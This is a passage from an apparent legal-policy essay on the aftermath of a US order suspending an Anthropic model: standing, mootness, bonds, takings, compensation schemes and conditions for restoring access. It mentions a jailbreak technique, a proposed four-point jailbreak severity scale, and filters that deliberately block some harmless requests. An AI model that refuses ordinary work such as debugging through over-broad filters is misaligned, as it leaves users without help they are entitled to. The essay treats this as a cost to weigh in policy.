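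That was probably enough. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the federal approval of California rules that bound only car makers, because the rules would predictably reduce fuel sales. American customers with no foreign staff would have had a slightly harder case, since the order did not forbid Anthropic from serving them. But Anthropic could not tell its users apart, so their loss was predictable too.

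People whom a model was protecting will rarely have standing to sue. A patient cannot easily show that a suspended model would have found the flaw that hackers later used against a hospital. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court required a feared injury to be "certainly impending". The same rule usually prevents suits by people who fear a dangerous model that an agency has left running. Courts therefore hear mostly from companies with contracts, whichever way the agency decides.

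### How a short order can escape review

A case becomes moot when a ruling could no longer make a practical difference to the plaintiff, and the court must dismiss it. Once Fable 5 was back, there was no order left to cancel. The federal rules give the government 60 days just to answer a complaint, more than three times as long as the June order lasted.

Mootness keeps judges from spending time on disputes that are over. But it also lets an agency suspend a model, obtain concessions from the developer and withdraw the order without defending its legal theory in court.

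Two exceptions limit this. If the defendant stops voluntarily, the case continues unless the defendant shows that it will not start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had removed Yonas Fikre from its No Fly List and promised not to put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough to end his case. Lutnick promised even less in his letter of 30 June, where he wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

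A court can also hear a dispute that ends too quickly to litigate and is likely to happen again to the same plaintiff. Eighteen days is short enough, but Legion would have had to show that it was itself likely to lose a model again.

Legion might therefore have kept its case alive, but it had little to gain. The APA does not provide damages, and Legion might not have recovered even its legal fees. A federal statute lets some small businesses recover fees from the government if they are the "prevailing party". In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held under a similar statute that plaintiffs do not prevail if they win only a preliminary injunction before their case becomes moot.

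Other companies have also ended their lawsuits after the government reversed its action. Huawei dropped a lawsuit in 2019 after the US government returned equipment it had seized two years earlier, but Huawei complained that it never received a full explanation, according to The Express Tribune's *Huawei drops lawsuit against US over seized equipment* (2019). *Lifting Of National Security Label Ends Chinese Co.'s Suit* (Aquino, 2021) reports that the Chinese software company Luokung agreed to end its case against a national security designation after winning a preliminary injunction. By then, a new executive order had allowed Americans to buy its shares again.

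Congress could require an independent review of every emergency order, including those the agency has withdrawn. An inspector general could do this without facing the limits that standing and mootness place on courts. So could a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes without waiting for a lawsuit. The review's findings would help the next company argue its case, and officials would know that they could not avoid scrutiny by withdrawing an order.

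### Security for a mistaken injunction

Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party wrongly restrained by a preliminary injunction can recover costs and damages from a bond or other security set at an amount the judge considers proper. That amount is usually the most the party can recover. In *W. R. Grace v. Local Union 759* (1983), the Supreme Court noted that a party injured by a mistaken injunction cannot recover damages without a bond.

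The rule gives little protection to a developer facing a government order. It covers only injunctions from a court, so it did not require the government to provide security for Lutnick's letter. If an agency has to sue for an injunction, the rule exempts the agency from providing security.

A developer that wins an injunction against the government must provide security, as Anthropic did with $100 in March. But only parties to the case can receive the money. If a court let a dangerous model keep running and criminals used it to shut down a hospital, the patients could not claim any of it. A judge could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to carry insurance for harm to people outside the case while it continues.

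### When the government has to pay for property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The government must pay even for a lawful and sensible taking, so the owner does not have to prove that officials made a mistake. This could help a developer whose model was safe but looked dangerous when officials issued the order.

A short suspension would rarely count as a taking that requires compensation. When the government restricts the use of property without seizing it, courts usually consider the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the restriction. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A claim based on losing a model for eighteen days would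 be much weaker.

Customers have an even weaker claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel below the market price when the government requisitioned the mill's entire output for the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed the customer nothing. Legion's contract with Anthropic seems similar.

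Deletion looks more like a taking because the owner loses the whole model, but the government could argue that an emergency made it necessary. In December 1941, the US Army destroyed oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. It paid for the fuel but not the terminals, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that it did not have to pay for them. More recently, police in McKinney, Texas, wrecked Vicki Baker's house while pursuing an armed fugitive who had hidden there. A federal appeals court held in 2023 that the Fifth Amendment does not require payment when officers have to damage property in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people.

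If intruders are already copying a model's weights, destroying the weights resembles the Manila case. The government would struggle to show an active emergency if the model is offline in secure storage. It might instead rely on *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedars that carried a disease harmful to apple trees, without paying for the cedars' value. No court seems to have applied these cases to a model's weights.

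### Compensation by statute

Legislatures can promise payment where the Constitution does not require it. Under American law, the government pays owners the fair market value of animals it destroys to control disease, unless the owner moved or handled them in violation of the disease rules. The payment encourages farmers to report disease, since they would have a reason to hide sick animals if they expected no compensation.

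A similar scheme for AI could pay a developer that promptly reported a flaw and refuse one that concealed its test results. It could also repay customers for losses they can document, such as the cost of switching to another model. The weights would be harder to value. A fixed cap, like the one for Canada's ostriches, is cheap to administer but may be far from the actual loss. Leaving the amount to a court, as the proposed British clause would, is slower.

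Under EU law, a company can be compensated for an official mistake only if the mistake was sufficiently serious and the company shows that it directly caused the loss. After the European Commission blocked a merger between the French companies Schneider Electric and Legrand, a court found that the Commission had not given Schneider a fair chance to answer one of its objections. In 2007 the court awarded Schneider compensation for part of its loss. Two years later the Court of Justice removed most of that award, because Schneider had itself decided to go ahead with the sale of Legrand at a reduced price. A company that proves it was denied a fair hearing may therefore still recover little.

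### How compensation changes a regulator's decision

Suppose an agency can suspend a hosted model for a month while it runs tests. If the model is dangerous and stays on, it will do $1 billion of harm. If it is safe, suspending it will cost the developer and its customers $200 million. Where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the agency should suspend it when

p × $1 billion > (1 − p) × $200 million

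This is true when p is above about 17 percent. Officials may use a different threshold, because they do not feel every loss equally. The table shows the results under three assumptions about what they take into account.

| Compensation | Cost of a mistaken suspension, as officials feel it | Harm from a dangerous model, as officials feel it | They suspend when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $1 billion | 2 percent |
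| The agency pays in full | $200 million | $1 billion | 17 percent |
| The agency pays in full, and officials care more about their budget than about the public | $200 million | $200 million | 50 percent |

Without compensation, officials would suspend a model that is only 5 percent likely to be dangerous. The suspension would prevent an expected $50 million of harm at an expected cost of $190 million. Making the agency pay compensation corrects this mistake because officials then count the developer's and customers' losses as their own.

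But compensation can also make officials too timid. In the last row, they would leave a model running even though it is 40 percent likely to be dangerous, accepting an expected $400 million of harm to avoid an expected $120 million in payments. The model's possible victims would suffer most, and they would have no claim on the compensation fund.

Splitting the compensation between the agency and the Treasury can help. If officials take only a fifth of the public harm into account, charging the agency a fifth of the compensation, or $40 million, brings the threshold back to 17 percent. Nobody can measure that fraction precisely, but the agency's share should clearly be small when the possible harm is a catastrophe that would not show up in its budget.

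If the agency owes compensation only when an order was mistaken, it has a reason not to admit mistakes and to keep the order in force, so someone outside the agency should decide whether the order was mistaken. A developer that expects full compensation may also test less carefully before release, so it should bear part of any loss that better testing would have prevented.

### Bringing a model back

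A developer needs to know what it must do before it can switch a hosted model back on. The commitments behind Lutnick's decision of 30 June, as Sobhan lists them, were general promises to address risks, cooperate and report malicious activity. None is a test that an outsider could check.

Anthropic has proposed a scale that could make such conditions more precise. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

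- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

An agency could publish the minimum score that justifies a suspension and lift the order when a repair brings the score below that threshold. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first point. Government testers should score serious cases themselves, because Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI services.

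New tests of a repaired model should measure how many harmless requests it blocks, as well as how many attacks. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A programmer whose ordinary debugging now goes to an older model because of Fable 5's new filter has not fully regained what they lost under the order.

Access may also return unevenly. Semafor reported that after the partial release of Mythos 5, many foreign governments and companies still did not know when they would regain access to either model. A published timetable would at least let them decide whether to wait.

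The government should also correct the public record. When the government lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Customers could not tell from this post whether the original flaw had been serious. Secrecy also lets errors persist. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's article states that there was no written order, although Lutnick's letter had reached Anthropic on the afternoon of 12 June. A proper correction would identify which findings were wrong and go to everyone who received the original warning.

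Some customers will not return even then. Chamberlain Hrdlicka advises companies to make sure they can replace any model without rebuilding their systems, and a customer that has done this may keep its new supplier. Sobhan reported that European lawmakers called Washington's control over access a "kill switch" and used it to argue for Europe's own AI systems.

A dispute with the government can also attract customers. Consumers drove "unprecedented demand" for Claude after the Pentagon announced the supply chain risk designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. But many of them were supporting Anthropic's position on military use, and a hospital choosing a supplier cares more about whether the model will still work next month. If the hospital's main worry is another sudden order, clear limits on when the government can issue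 one would probably reassure it, but a better filter will not.
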